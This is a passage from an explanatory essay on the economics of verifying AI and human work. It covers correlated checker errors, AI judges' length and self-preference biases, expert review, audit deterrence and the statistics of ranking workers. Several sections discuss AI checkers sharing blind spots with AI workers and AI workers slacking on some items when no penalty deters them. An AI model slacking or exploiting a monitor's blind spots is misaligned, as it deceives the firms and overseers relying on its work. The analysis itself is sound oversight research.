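Bundling makes this much cheaper. Suppose two workers get the same ten images, and each earns a single wage *W* only if they agree on all ten. A worker who looks at every image spends 20 cents' worth of effort. One who approves everything without looking still has about a 60% chance of agreeing on all ten, so *W* has to be about 0.20/0.40, or 50 cents, to make looking worthwhile. That is 5 cents per image for each worker, or 10 cents for both. Bohren and Kravitz find that the best scheme costs slightly less, because the firm doesn't need to duplicate every image.

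The second worker is there only to give the first a reason to look at the images. If Ines expects Tom to approve everything, she does best to approve everything too, since she will always agree with him without having to look. The two then agree perfectly, and the obscene images get through. Comparison also requires work with a definite answer. Two people will write different sales letters even if both letters are good, so the manager can't judge quality from the difference.

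AI workers make duplication easy to order but may make it less informative, because copies of one model are prone to the same mistakes. The same goes for checkers. Suppose two checkers each miss a share *p* of faults, and their misses have a correlation of ρ. The share that both miss is

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

If two checkers each miss 20% of faults and their misses are independent, 4% of faults get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, that share rises to 0.04 + 0.08 = 12%. Adding the second checker then cuts undetected faults from 20% to 12%, though the manager may have expected 4%.

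Adding more checkers may hardly help. Suppose each checker misses a fifth of faults, and all checkers reach the same verdict on half of the faults but judge the other half independently. The correlation between their verdicts is then 0.5. They will all miss a fifth of the first half, which is 10% of all faults, however many checkers the manager adds. Five fully independent checkers would together miss only 0.03%.

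Kim, Garg and colleagues measured this kind of overlap across more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. A manager who buys a checker from another supplier should therefore expect some benefit, but less than if the models' errors were independent. Combining different kinds of check, such as a test and a reader, probably helps more, because a reader can notice confusing code that runs correctly and a test can catch a slip that any reader would overlook.

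### AI judges

An AI judge is a model that reads a piece of work and scores it, usually against a rubric (a list of weighted criteria). It can score almost anything a model can read or view, including work that no test can cover. An AI manager working without people will depend heavily on AI judges.

An AI judge can check qualities of code that tests don't cover. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark designed to measure whether a project's maintainer, the person who decides what goes into an open-source program, would accept (or "merge") a model's change. It cites experiments by the research organisation METR, in which models with high scores on earlier benchmarks often wrote code that maintainers wouldn't accept. More than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours per task turning their own standards into criteria. Tests check that the program works, and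 an AI judge checks qualities such as readability and whether the code follows the project's conventions. A change that fails any criterion marked as a "blocker" scores zero.

In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to write a single helper function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings several lines long, it used the helper for the first line and printed the rest the old way. The output is the same today, so an ordinary test would pass. But if somebody later changes the helper to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line of each of these warnings will go there. The maintainer had made this flaw a blocker.

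Lu and colleagues also looked for flaws in their own rubrics. Each task's writer tried to pass with a deliberately bad solution, as a lazy programmer might, and then checked that a valid solution unlike the standard one would pass. When the task required a model to write tests, they ran those tests on the original faulty program, because a meaningful test has to fail there. They report an 81% lower rate of false positives than on SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark that OpenAI recommended in place of SWE-bench Verified.

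Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, released *FrontierCode 2.0* in October 2026, with larger tasks and stricter criteria. Many of the new criteria cover things a careful worker would do without being told, such as fixing the same bug in a second place that the request didn't mention. The best model at release, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version. A change that clears every blocker can still lose points for style, so these scores don't measure the share of changes a maintainer would merge.

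FrontierCode's judge grades each task using a rubric that an expert spent a week preparing for it. An AI manager that assigns fifty different tickets would have to write its own rubrics or judge without them. So the benchmark is good evidence that experts can write standards a model can apply, but much weaker evidence that a model could write them itself.

Open-ended work has no answer key, so researchers usually test AI judges by measuring how often they agree with experts. Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *GDPval* (2025), for tasks from 44 occupations. Experts compared finished pieces of work in pairs without knowing who or what had produced them. Two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an AI judge agreed with the experts 66% of the time. Random guessing would agree about half the time. The judge came close to the experts' rate partly because the experts often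 disagreed with each other.

Agreement was higher on everyday questions to chatbots, even though the judge was a much older model. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. High agreement doesn't prove that the judge is accurate, though, because confident prose could mislead both the judge and the experts.

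Zheng and colleagues also tested whether length alone sways a judge. They took answers that contained lists and padded them by restating the same points in other words. GPT-4 preferred the padded answer in 9% of cases, while GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude preferred it in 91%. All three models are long obsolete, but they differed so much that a firm can't assume its judge is free of this bias and has to test the particular model it uses. It can easily do this with padded versions of its own documents.

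AI judges can also favour their own output. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had each model score its own summaries and those written by other models and by people. The models gave their own summaries higher scores than people thought they deserved, and models that were better at recognising their own writing favoured it more strongly. In a mixed team, this bias could give AI workers that run on the manager's model an advantage over Ines, if she is a person, and over AI workers from other companies. Hiding the author's name wouldn't solve the problem, since the judge can respond to the style.

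### Expert review

An expert reviewer examines the work and its background, then gives a verdict, often with reasons and a list of things to fix. Unlike a judge tied to a rubric, the reviewer can raise problems that nobody thought to list, so expert review is the usual choice for design, legal advice, research and other work where the brief itself may be flawed or incomplete.

Expert reviewers also miss flaws. Three experts had independently reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI published the set in 2024, but it still included the 82 flawed problems. When Cognition used an AI agent to audit the tasks for FrontierCode 2.0, the agent found a security hole in code that a project had already accepted. People confirmed the hole and reported it to the maintainers. In 80% of the tasks, the final reference solution differed from the change that the project had merged.

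The freelance marketplace Upwork has tested expert review on a wider range of office work. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used 322 real jobs that clients had paid for, in fields such as accounting, translation, engineering and marketing. Experienced freelancers broke each job into 5 to 20 criteria and graded AI agents' work against them. A job counted as complete only if the work met every criterion labelled critical or important. If the work failed, the agent could try again with the reviewer's comments.

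| Model | Complete at first attempt | Complete after one round of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% |

These are 2025 models working without web access, so their performance levels are out of date. The gains may not be due to the feedback. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You* reports that Upwork's researchers acknowledge they didn't give the agents a second attempt without it. If Claude had succeeded on 19% of its failed jobs simply by trying again, that would account for its entire gain. Yi and colleagues also note that meeting the rubric is not quite the same as satisfying the client.

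People Managing People concludes from the results that agents can finish work that is easy to verify. Upwork's data don't support this very well. Admin support, which is mostly data entry and transcription, had some of the lowest first-attempt completion rates, at 21% for Claude and 6% for each of the other two models. Requirements for spreadsheet rows and columns made up 7.5% of all criteria but 9.4% of the failures, even though anyone can easily check whether a column is missing. So a manager should ask separately whether AI workers can do a job and whether anybody can check it.

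Upwork's head of AI, Andrew Rabinovich, told the same publication that more than 90% of the work on the platform is qualitative, and that checking such work is largely unsolved. The argument for keeping human judgement depends on how much work is hard to measure, and this is one of the few figures anyone has offered. But Upwork sells access to human experts, and "qualitative" is a broad label. The benchmark's freelancers turned job descriptions for writing and marketing into pass-or-fail criteria, although Upwork had selected simple, well-defined jobs.

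An AI manager's feedback may do less good than an expert's. Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, had two teams of AI agents each write a business report on each of 43 laptops, using product specifications and customer reviews. In the first team, an AI manager could order up to two revisions, and in the second it could only comment. A panel of five AI judges rated the second team's reports higher for usefulness (4.72 against 4.62 out of 5) and clarity. The first team's initial drafts were indistinguishable from the second team's reports on measures such as vocabulary and hedging. After revision, the first team's reports contained 53% more words such as "may" and "could", and each round of revision was associated with a drop of 0.14 points in clarity.

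The same five models wrote and judged the reports, but favouritism probably doesn't explain the gap. Each pair of reports had the same models in the same roles, so any favouritism would have raised both scores. A bigger concern is that the judges may have been wrong to prefer the bolder reports. Some of the laptops had only five customer reviews, which is often too little evidence to say more than "may".

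Agachan and colleagues conclude that a manager's authority improves quality when the manager can verify the work and harms it otherwise. For this kind of report, their experiment supports the claim that authority harms quality when the manager can't verify the work. It gives little support to the claim that authority improves work the manager can verify, because the technical specifications, the part of the reports that anyone could verify, were equally accurate in both teams.

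### When there is more work than reviewers can read

Even a good reviewer is useful only if she reads the work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief ordered them to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before accepting. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 a month, up from 21.2.

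The number of pull requests had more than tripled, but the number of people reviewing them had grown by only half. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which human reviewers left a written comment fell from 39% to 21%, while the share they approved without comment stayed at about half. The company measured success by the number of merged pull requests, which didn't reflect any of these changes in review.

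Elsewhere, the amount of human review varies a good deal. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those that did. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that it depends more on who submits the changes than on the use of AI. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found much less oversight in a broader collection of projects, where most AI-generated pull requests received no review and AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest. They also warn that a human who appears in a review record may only have been giving instructions to an agent. The number of reviews a firm records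 is therefore only a proxy for human control.

### Waiting for the outcome

The remaining method is to wait and see whether the software breaks or the client comes back. This requires no rubric or expert, and the result can be very close to what the owner cares about. It suits work whose effects appear quickly and have few other causes. For other work, the result comes too late to help, or reflects luck and other people's decisions.

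One sign of bad code is a revert, a change that undoes an earlier one. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reverts did not become a larger share of pull requests after developers adopted AI, and developers were not especially likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix. But He and colleagues estimate that the number of reverts did rise. At the level of AI use reached in April 2026, they estimate, each developer produced 1.8 times as many pull requests and 1.4 times as many reverts. Some faults may also have gone unreverted because nobody noticed them, since fewer people were reading the code.

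Other problems take longer to appear. Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) found in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* that developers rework code written by AI agents more over time than code written by people. That may mean the agents' code was worse to begin with, though people also rewrite code because a project is growing quickly.

The company's developers don't seem to have reached the target by gaming it. He and colleagues found that the typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so people weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. Features and bug fixes also grew faster than routine maintenance, and longer hours explained at most a fifth of the increase. He and colleagues point out that these findings don't show what the extra code was worth.

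In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) come closer to an answer by following the work of more than 100,000 GitHub developers further towards the customer. Developers who had adopted the full range of AI coding tools made 180% more commits (individual recorded changes to code), worked on 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases (finished versions that users can install).

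Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one makes up very poorly for a lack of the other. A simplified version with a single stage and equal weights shows how strong this effect is. If *C* is the amount of code and *H* the human effort, both equal to 1 at the start, output is

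(½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Raising *C* to 2.8, the reported increase in commits, raises output by only 24%. Even unlimited code would raise output by at most 26% if *H* stayed the same. A manager who ranked developers by commits would therefore see a far larger improvement than one who counted releases.

The number of releases doesn't show how valuable the software is, since nobody has to use it. Demirer and colleagues therefore looked at four large marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any. A growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. The data can't show whether the extra apps are poor or customers need more time to discover them. A manager who waited for usage figures before judging the developers would have the same difficulty, because a good app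 that nobody has found yet has the same figures as a bad one.

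## What checking costs, and how much of it a firm can afford

Suppose that one of Ravi's changes to the payment system has a 5% chance of containing a serious fault, that a reviewer catches 80% of such faults, and that a fault costs the firm $500 if it reaches customers. A review then saves 0.05 × 0.8 × $500 = $20 on average, so it is worth doing if it costs less than that. In general, a firm should check an item if

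error rate × detection rate × loss > cost of the check

This leaves out false alarms. If the reviewer also rejects 10% of sound changes, and each false alarm costs $30 to sort out, that adds 0.95 × 0.1 × $30 = $2.85 per change and reduces the value of the review to about $17.

A second review of the same item saves much less than the first. The first leaves 1% of changes faulty, so a second that caught 80% of the remaining faults would save only $4, or less if both reviewers tend to miss the same faults.

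Checking work that rarely goes wrong but is expensive when it does is often worth more than checking work with frequent, minor errors. Suppose a check catches 80% of mistakes. If one support reply in ten contains a mistake that costs $5, checking a reply is worth 40 cents, while checking a database migration is worth $200 if one in 200 goes wrong at a cost of $50,000.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* models workers who choose how much to delegate to AI and how much to verify, and finds that arbitrarily small differences in their ability to verify can lead to sharply different behaviour. For example, suppose 5% of the work is faulty, a check costs $20 of a worker's time, and the worker bears the $500 loss from a missed fault. Under the checking rule, a worker who catches 81% of faults saves an average of $20.25 per check and should check everything, while one who catches 79% saves $19.75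 and should check nothing.

### When work becomes cheaper than checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply a similar comparison to the whole economy. They line up all tasks from 0, the easiest to automate, to 1, the hardest. For an AI system, task *i* costs

*c*_A(*i*) = *i* / *K*

Here *K* combines computing power with accumulated knowledge, so more of either makes every task cheaper to automate. Firms automate a task when this cost is below the wage *w*. For a person to verify the result costs

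*c*_H(*i*) = *w* · *t*(*i*) / *S*

*S* is the checker's experience, and *t* is how long it takes to learn whether the result is good. This time ranges from milliseconds for a programming error that the computer rejects to years for a venture capital investment. Firms verify the result when the cost of doing so is below *B*, the most they are willing to pay.

The two conditions divide work into four zones, shown here with examples from Ravi's company:

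| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone: answering a routine ticket | Runaway risk zone: designing a payment system to last ten years |
| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone: rewiring the office | Pure tacit zone: winning a large customer's trust |

The measurability gap is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. The verifiable share is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply and people can afford to verify. Say AI can do 60 of a firm's 100 tasks cheaply, people can afford to verify 50, and 40 are in both groups. The measurability gap is 10 percentage points and the verifiable share is 40%. But 20 tasks are in the runaway risk zone, where AI can do the work cheaply and people can't afford to verify it. The gap is smaller than the zone because it also subtracts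 the 10 tasks that people can afford to verify but AI can't yet do cheaply. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that their gap can understate the risk in this way. If computing then becomes so cheap that AI can do all 100 tasks, the verifiable share rises to 50%, but the runaway risk zone grows from 20 tasks to 50.

Automation can also make verification more expensive. In the model, people gain experience through routine work or practice, and lose it over time. If they spend 30% of their time on routine work and 10% on practice, and AI takes over all the routine work, their experience eventually falls to a quarter of its former level, and verification costs four times as much at the same wage. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop" and cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. More practice, including on AI simulations,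 could make up the loss.

Hiring a more experienced expert may not lower the cost of checking, because pay can rise faster than experience. If pay grows with experience to the power of 1.5, someone with four times the experience earns eight times as much but needs a quarter of the time, so her verdict costs twice as much.

The formula for verification costs is questionable because it makes the cost proportional to the time before the outcome is known. An expert who spends two days reading Ravi's design costs two days' pay, whether its flaws would show up next week or in two years. Catalini and colleagues reply that the firm is also paying her to be responsible for the outcome until then. That is a real cost, but it is more like an insurance premium than an inspection fee, and an insurer could take on that responsibility without understanding the design as well as she does.

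### What the model proves and what it assumes

Some of the results follow from the definitions. A firm can't have more tasks in the safe zone than it can afford to verify, whoever does the verifying. And if automation keeps getting cheaper while verification costs stay the same, AI will eventually do every task that nobody can afford to verify.

The prediction that the gap will keep widening depends on the assumption that only people can verify work. In the model, computing power lowers the cost of automation but doesn't affect the cost of verification. Catalini and colleagues also define verification in a way that keeps it human, because they count a check as execution once it becomes measurable, as when a program has to pass an automated test. A firm that replaces an hour of human review with a reliable test saves that hour, but under this definition it has only moved work from verification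 to execution.

The model also assumes that only verified AI work adds to production, which makes unverified work look worse than it often is. For example, if one of Ravi's changes is worth $100 and has a 5% chance of causing a $500 fault, it is worth $75 on average even if nobody checks it.

A task can even enter the runaway risk zone because the AI worker has improved. Suppose a review costs $10, and the firm sets *B* to the value of a review under the checking rule. When 5% of changes are faulty, a review is worth $20, so the firm reviews every change and 1% of faults still get through. If the worker improves until only 1% of its changes are faulty, a review is worth $4 and the firm stops reviewing. Customers see as many faults as before, and the firm saves $10 per change. But the firm needs to know that the error rate has fallen to 1%, which it can learn only by checking some of the work.

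The warning drawn from the model is more convincing where a firm doesn't bear the full cost of its mistakes. If customers bear $400 of the $500 loss, a review worth $20 overall is worth only $4 to the firm. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect firms to pay for expert verification in fields where liability is high, such as healthcare, finance and defence, and to skip it where harm is spread across many people or appears late. They propose strict liability and compulsory insurance to close the gap between what a review is worth to the firm and what it is worth overall. In Murray's *Seeing real value from AI*, Catalini predicts that the firms that profit will be those that understand the risks and can underwrite them.

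### Can AI make checking cheaper too?

If AI makes work cheaper, it may make checking cheaper too. FrontierCode's maintainers spent more than 40 hours per task writing criteria, but an AI judge can then apply those criteria to any number of attempts. At $100 an hour, 40 hours cost $4,000, which is $80 per item if the firm uses the criteria 50 times and 40 cents if it uses them 10,000 times. So for repetitive work, the human time needed for checking doesn't have to grow with output.

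Catalini and colleagues extend their model to let a firm use whichever checker is cheaper, human or AI. The AI checker gets cheaper as computing power grows, so more tasks appear affordable to verify. They argue that this appearance may be false, because an AI worker and its AI checker can share blind spots.

They express this through alignment, τ, which measures how closely the AI's work follows what people intended. It settles at

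τ = *T* / (*T* + η · gap)

*T* is the human time spent on oversight, and η is how strongly a measurability gap makes the AI deviate from people's intentions. When AI checks AI, the paper multiplies η by a penalty κ for correlated errors and assumes that κ is much larger than 1.

Let *T* = 0.5 and η = 1. With only human checkers and a gap of 0.5, alignment is 0.5. If AI checkers reduce the gap to 0.1, alignment rises to 0.63 when κ is 3 but falls to 0.33 when κ is 10. AI checking shrinks the gap by a factor of 5 in this example, so it helps whenever κ is below 5. Catalini and colleagues don't estimate κ, so their model shows how AI checking could backfire but doesn't establish that it will.

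An extra checker can do harm when a firm relies on it and relaxes its other checks. Shared errors alone don't make it harmful, because it usually still catches some faults that the first checker missed. Fahn and Li, two economists at the University of Hong Kong, point to evidence that people scrutinise work less once an algorithm has checked it. Suppose a person working alone catches 80% of faults. The firm adds an AI checker that catches 60%, and the person relaxes and now catches only 40%. Even if their errors are independent, the two together miss 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of faults, up from the 20% that the person missed alone.

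Catalini and colleagues accept that checking can be cheap in some fields, such as mathematics. They also recommend software that helps experts see what an AI system has done. But they object to removing the human expert from work where nobody can define a correct result in advance, which includes much of what managers do.

### The burden of polished output

Fahn and Li argue that AI has also made some work harder to check. Before AI, poor work often looked poor, so a manager could reject some of it at a glance. AI can give a weak report the fluency and formatting of a good one, so someone has to read it closely to tell the difference. Fahn and Li call this extra effort the "evaluation tax".

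Suppose 20 of every 100 reports are weak, and 15 of those looked weak before AI. A manager could send those 15 back unread and read the other 85, of which 5, or about 6%, were weak. If AI makes all 100 look good, the manager has 100 reports to read instead of 85, and each is more than three times as likely to be weak.

It is tempting to approve whatever looks finished. Fahn and Li give the example of a 237-page report that Deloitte Australia wrote for the Australian government. The report contained apparent AI errors, including references to papers that don't exist, and in October 2025 the firm agreed to refund part of its fee.

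Even a manager with time to read everything would also have to look up every reference and test every argument. Fahn and Li think this still takes human effort when the work depends heavily on judgement. They recommend putting some of that effort into writing specifications and tests before the AI begins, and promoting employees who catch errors. Otherwise, they expect firms to break complex jobs into standard pieces that are easier to check.

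### Auditing a sample

A firm that can't afford to check everything can audit, which means fully checking a sample that the worker can't predict. Suppose Ravi would save $20 worth of effort by slacking on an item. An audit detects slacking 80% of the time, and he loses $400 if it does. Slacking doesn't pay if

audit rate × detection rate × penalty ≥ gain from slacking

The audit rate must be at least $20 / (0.8 × $400) = 6.25%, or one item in 16. If each audit costs $30, auditing at that rate costs an average of less than $2 per item. In the earlier example, the faults a check finds are worth only $20 per item, so they don't justify its cost. Checking a small sample can still be worthwhile because it deters slacking on everything else.

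The rule assumes that audits never accuse a careful worker. If 10% of audits of careful work wrongly find slacking, Ravi has less reason to be careful, because he may lose the $400 anyway. His incentive depends on the difference between that 10% and the 80% chance that an audit catches real slacking, so the firm has to audit about 7.1% of items to deter him.

The smaller the penalty, the more of Ravi's work the firm has to audit. If the most he can lose is $100, it has to audit a quarter of his work. If the most he can lose is $25, it has to audit all of it, and below that even auditing everything isn't enough.

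*The Verification Shift* (Deloitte-HKU Lab for Organizational Transformation, 2026) warns that reviewers paid mainly for speed will tend to approve work without examining it. A manager can test reviewers by planting faults. If one item in 20 contains a planted fault that any careful reader would find, and approving an item unread saves the reviewer $10, then the penalty for missing a planted fault must be at least $200 to remove the gain from not reading.

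Audits can't deter an AI worker that gains by slacking if it bears no penalty, because the left side of the audit rule's inequality is then zero at every audit rate. The firm could describe a penalty in the worker's instructions, but the models in Malenfant's game differed widely in how closely they followed written payoffs, so it can't calculate a model's response from the size of the penalty.

Audits of AI workers are still useful because they can show the firm when to correct work and when to retrain or replace the worker. In retraining, the firm can penalise detected slacking as heavily as it likes, since nobody has to pay the penalty. But the penalty shapes how the next version of the worker behaves and doesn't deter the current one.

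A firm can learn more from each audit of AI workers than from each audit of people, because many copies can share the same habits. If every copy slacks on 2% of items and an audit detects this 80% of the time, 100 audits have about an 80% chance of finding at least one case. The number of audits needed is the same whether the copies produce ten thousand items or ten million. Catalini and colleagues expect sampling to become inevitable because human experts can't keep up with AI output, but a firm doesn't need to check everything to estimate average quality. Sampling is a poor defence against rare disasters, though. If one item in 100,000 has a particular fault that would ruin the firm, 400 random audits have only a 0.4% chance of including one.

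### When careful work becomes harder to pay for

With human workers, the penalty is often limited to the pay the firm can withhold. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) uses this limit to show how AI could lead firms to redesign jobs. In its model, careful work always produces a good result, while minimal effort does so only sometimes. The firm sees the result but can't base a contract on effort, and wages can't be negative.

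Suppose careful work costs Tom $10 worth of effort and minimal work costs him $4, but minimal work succeeds only half the time. A good result is worth $28 to the firm, which pays him a wage *W* for it and nothing for a bad one. Tom works carefully if

*W* − 10 ≥ 0.5*W* − 4

The firm therefore has to pay Tom at least $12. It keeps $16, and he gets $2 more than his effort costs him. The audit rule gives the same answer, since minimal work saves him $6 but gives him a 50% chance of losing his $12 wage.

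Now AI reduces the cost of careful work to $9 and of minimal work to $1. The difference between them has grown from $6 to $8, so the wage for careful work has to rise to $16, which leaves the firm $12. If Tom has no better offer, the firm can instead pay him $1 for minimal work and expect a profit of 0.5 × $28 − $1 = $13. The firm therefore chooses minimal work, so it earns $3 less than before AI, and Tom loses his $2.

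The firm might want to ban the AI tool, but a ban works only if the firm can enforce it. Under the old $12 wage, Tom could use the tool secretly, do minimal work and expect to gain $5. The firm's choice also depends on Tom's other options. If he could gain $3 elsewhere, the firm would have to pay $4 for minimal work and would earn only $10, so it would keep paying for careful work.

Fahn and colleagues predict that firms will move jobs away from discretion, verification and responsibility for quality, towards narrower work that only has to be satisfactory. They assume that AI makes minimal work easier by more than it makes careful work easier. They cite evidence from writing and customer support, where AI helped weaker workers most. This evidence fits the assumption but doesn't measure how much effort the work takes. Under their model, a tool that mainly made careful work easier would have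 the opposite effect.

A firm with only AI workers avoids this cost because it doesn't have to pay them extra to be careful. A firm still pays it if it follows Catalini and colleagues' advice and keeps human experts to check AI output. These experts' job is almost entirely careful work that is hard to observe, the kind of job the model predicts firms will cut back.

### How managers check an "AI employee"

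How carefully people check AI work may also depend on what their company calls the AI. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a study by Boston University and the Boston Consulting Group. They surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 23% of whom said their organisations already listed AI agents on charts of staff or workflows.

In the experiment, managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Human resources managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budgets. Some managers read that they had produced the drafts themselves with an AI tool, some that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had produced them, and the rest that a human employee called Alex had. The documents were the same regardless of the stated source. The analysis covers 813 managers.

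Across the whole sample, the label made no statistically significant difference to any of the main outcomes. Among managers whose organisations already had AI agents on their charts, the "AI employee" label had these effects compared with the "AI tool" label:

| Outcome | AI tool | Change with AI employee |
|---|---|---|
| Review accuracy (0 to 1) | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Asked for another review when it could cost them | 50% | +22 points |
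| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 51% | −9 points |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | 19% | +8 points |

The accuracy score, which combines the share of errors managers caught with the share of their flags that were correct, fell by about 16%. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that managers found 18% fewer errors but doesn't mention that the effect appeared only in this subgroup.

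The size of the effects is uncertain because the subgroup was fairly small. If it made up 23% of the final sample, it had about 187 managers, or about 62 per label. The descriptions also differed in more than the label. The finance managers read that they had only recently started using the AI tool, but that ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months, which might have made ALEX-3 seem more trustworthy. That probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the human Alex had also been there for six months and the managers' accuracy did not fall for him.

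The extra requests for review may not have been a mistake. The experiment rewarded managers for requesting another review if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and penalised them for requesting one if they had caught more. Managers who knew they had read carelessly were therefore right to ask. In a company, though, the second review takes up somebody else's time. Matthew Kropp of BCG, one of the researchers, calls this "passing the buck" in Rogelberg's *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (2026).

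Wiles and colleagues suggest that the label shifts blame to something that can't be held responsible. One manager told them that nobody would give the AI a low performance review or withhold its bonus. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, describes an organisation that named its agent Kevin and, when something went wrong, asked why Kevin had made a mistake. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles recommends that every agent have a human owner who answers for its errors. The audit rule could then apply to the owner, who has pay and a job to lose, but a fully automated firm has no employee to take that role.

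## How scores become rankings and task assignments

Suppose that in the long run Ines succeeds at 85% of her tasks and Tom at 80%, and that each does 40 tasks a month. Ines then averages 34 successes a month and Tom 32, but luck typically moves each total by two or three. Tom will finish ahead of Ines in about 23% of months and level with her in another 10%. A manager who ranks them on one month's results can easily get the order wrong, even if every task is checked correctly.

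The usual statistical standard allows a 5% chance of seeing a difference between two equal workers, and asks for an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If the workers' success rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, each has to do about this many comparable tasks:

*n* = 7.85 · [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Telling a worker who succeeds 85% of the time from one who succeeds 80% of the time takes about 900 tasks each, or nearly two years' work. A larger gap, such as 90% versus 60%, takes only about 30 tasks each.

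An imperfect judge makes the gap between Ines and Tom look smaller. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an AI judge that passes 90% of good work and 30% of bad work. This judge would pass 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.3 = 81% of Ines's tasks and 78% of Tom's. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 3, and the number of tasks needed rises to about 2,800 each, or six years' work. Lee and colleagues correct for this by subtracting 0.3 from each observed rate and dividing by 0.6, which recovers the true rates of 85% and 80%. But dividing by 0.6 magnifies the noise as much as the gap, so the manager still needs about 2,800 tasks from each worker.

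A manager doesn't always need this much certainty. If she picks whoever did better over 40 perfectly checked tasks, and tosses a coin when they tie, she will choose Ines about 72% of the time. Each wrong choice lowers the expected success rate by 5 points, so on average she loses 1.4 points compared with always choosing Ines. Tossing a coin every time would lose 2.5. Workers who are hard to rank are usually close in quality, so choosing the wrong one for the next ticket does little harm. Dismissal is different because it may be impossible to reverse, and much of the harm falls on the person who loses the job.

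Picking the best of many workers adds a further error. If five workers each succeed 80% of the time and are scored on 40 tasks, the highest of the five scores will average about 87%. A manager who copies the top scorer should expect that worker's results to drop, and should test it on new tasks before concluding that it is better than the others.

Giving two workers the same tasks reduces the evidence needed to compare them, because an unusually hard task then lowers both scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this paired comparison for AI models, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that the extra precision requires no more testing if both models have already done the same tasks. If the correlation between Ines's and Tom's results were 0.5, about 450 shared tasks would compare them as precisely as 900 separate tasks each. Human teams can rarely arrange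 this, but having AI workers duplicate tasks is inexpensive.

Evaluators often rank AI models on too little evidence. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing models, reanalysed a public comparison and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If an evaluator's standard error is half its true value, she needs four times as many tasks as she thinks.

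### When the judge treats workers differently

If the judge's error rates are the same for both workers, the measured gap between Ines and Tom shrinks, but Ines stays ahead. But if Tom's work is more polished, the judge might pass 60% of his bad work and only 30% of hers. It would then pass 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 84% of Tom's tasks and 81% of Ines's. Judging more tasks would only make the manager more confident in the wrong ranking. Applying the correction above to both workers would raise Tom's score to 90% and Ines's to 85%, widening Tom's false lead from 3 points to 5.

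Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this in real data. AI judges graded two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology and mathematics questions with known answers. Fiedler measured each judge's quality on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 means the judge is as likely to pass a wrong answer as a right one. On the biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Correcting both models' results with the same error rates could produce a confident but wrong ranking.

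The remedy is to measure the judge's errors separately for each worker, which requires samples of work whose quality is already known. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, estimating a success rate to within a 10-point range took about 200 answers graded by people, even with unlimited grades from the AI judge. That range is twice the gap between Ines and Tom. A fully automated firm has no people to grade the sample, so it would have to rely on tests, known answers or later outcomes, which are scarcest for the work that most needs a judge.

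### Unequal tasks and pairwise comparison

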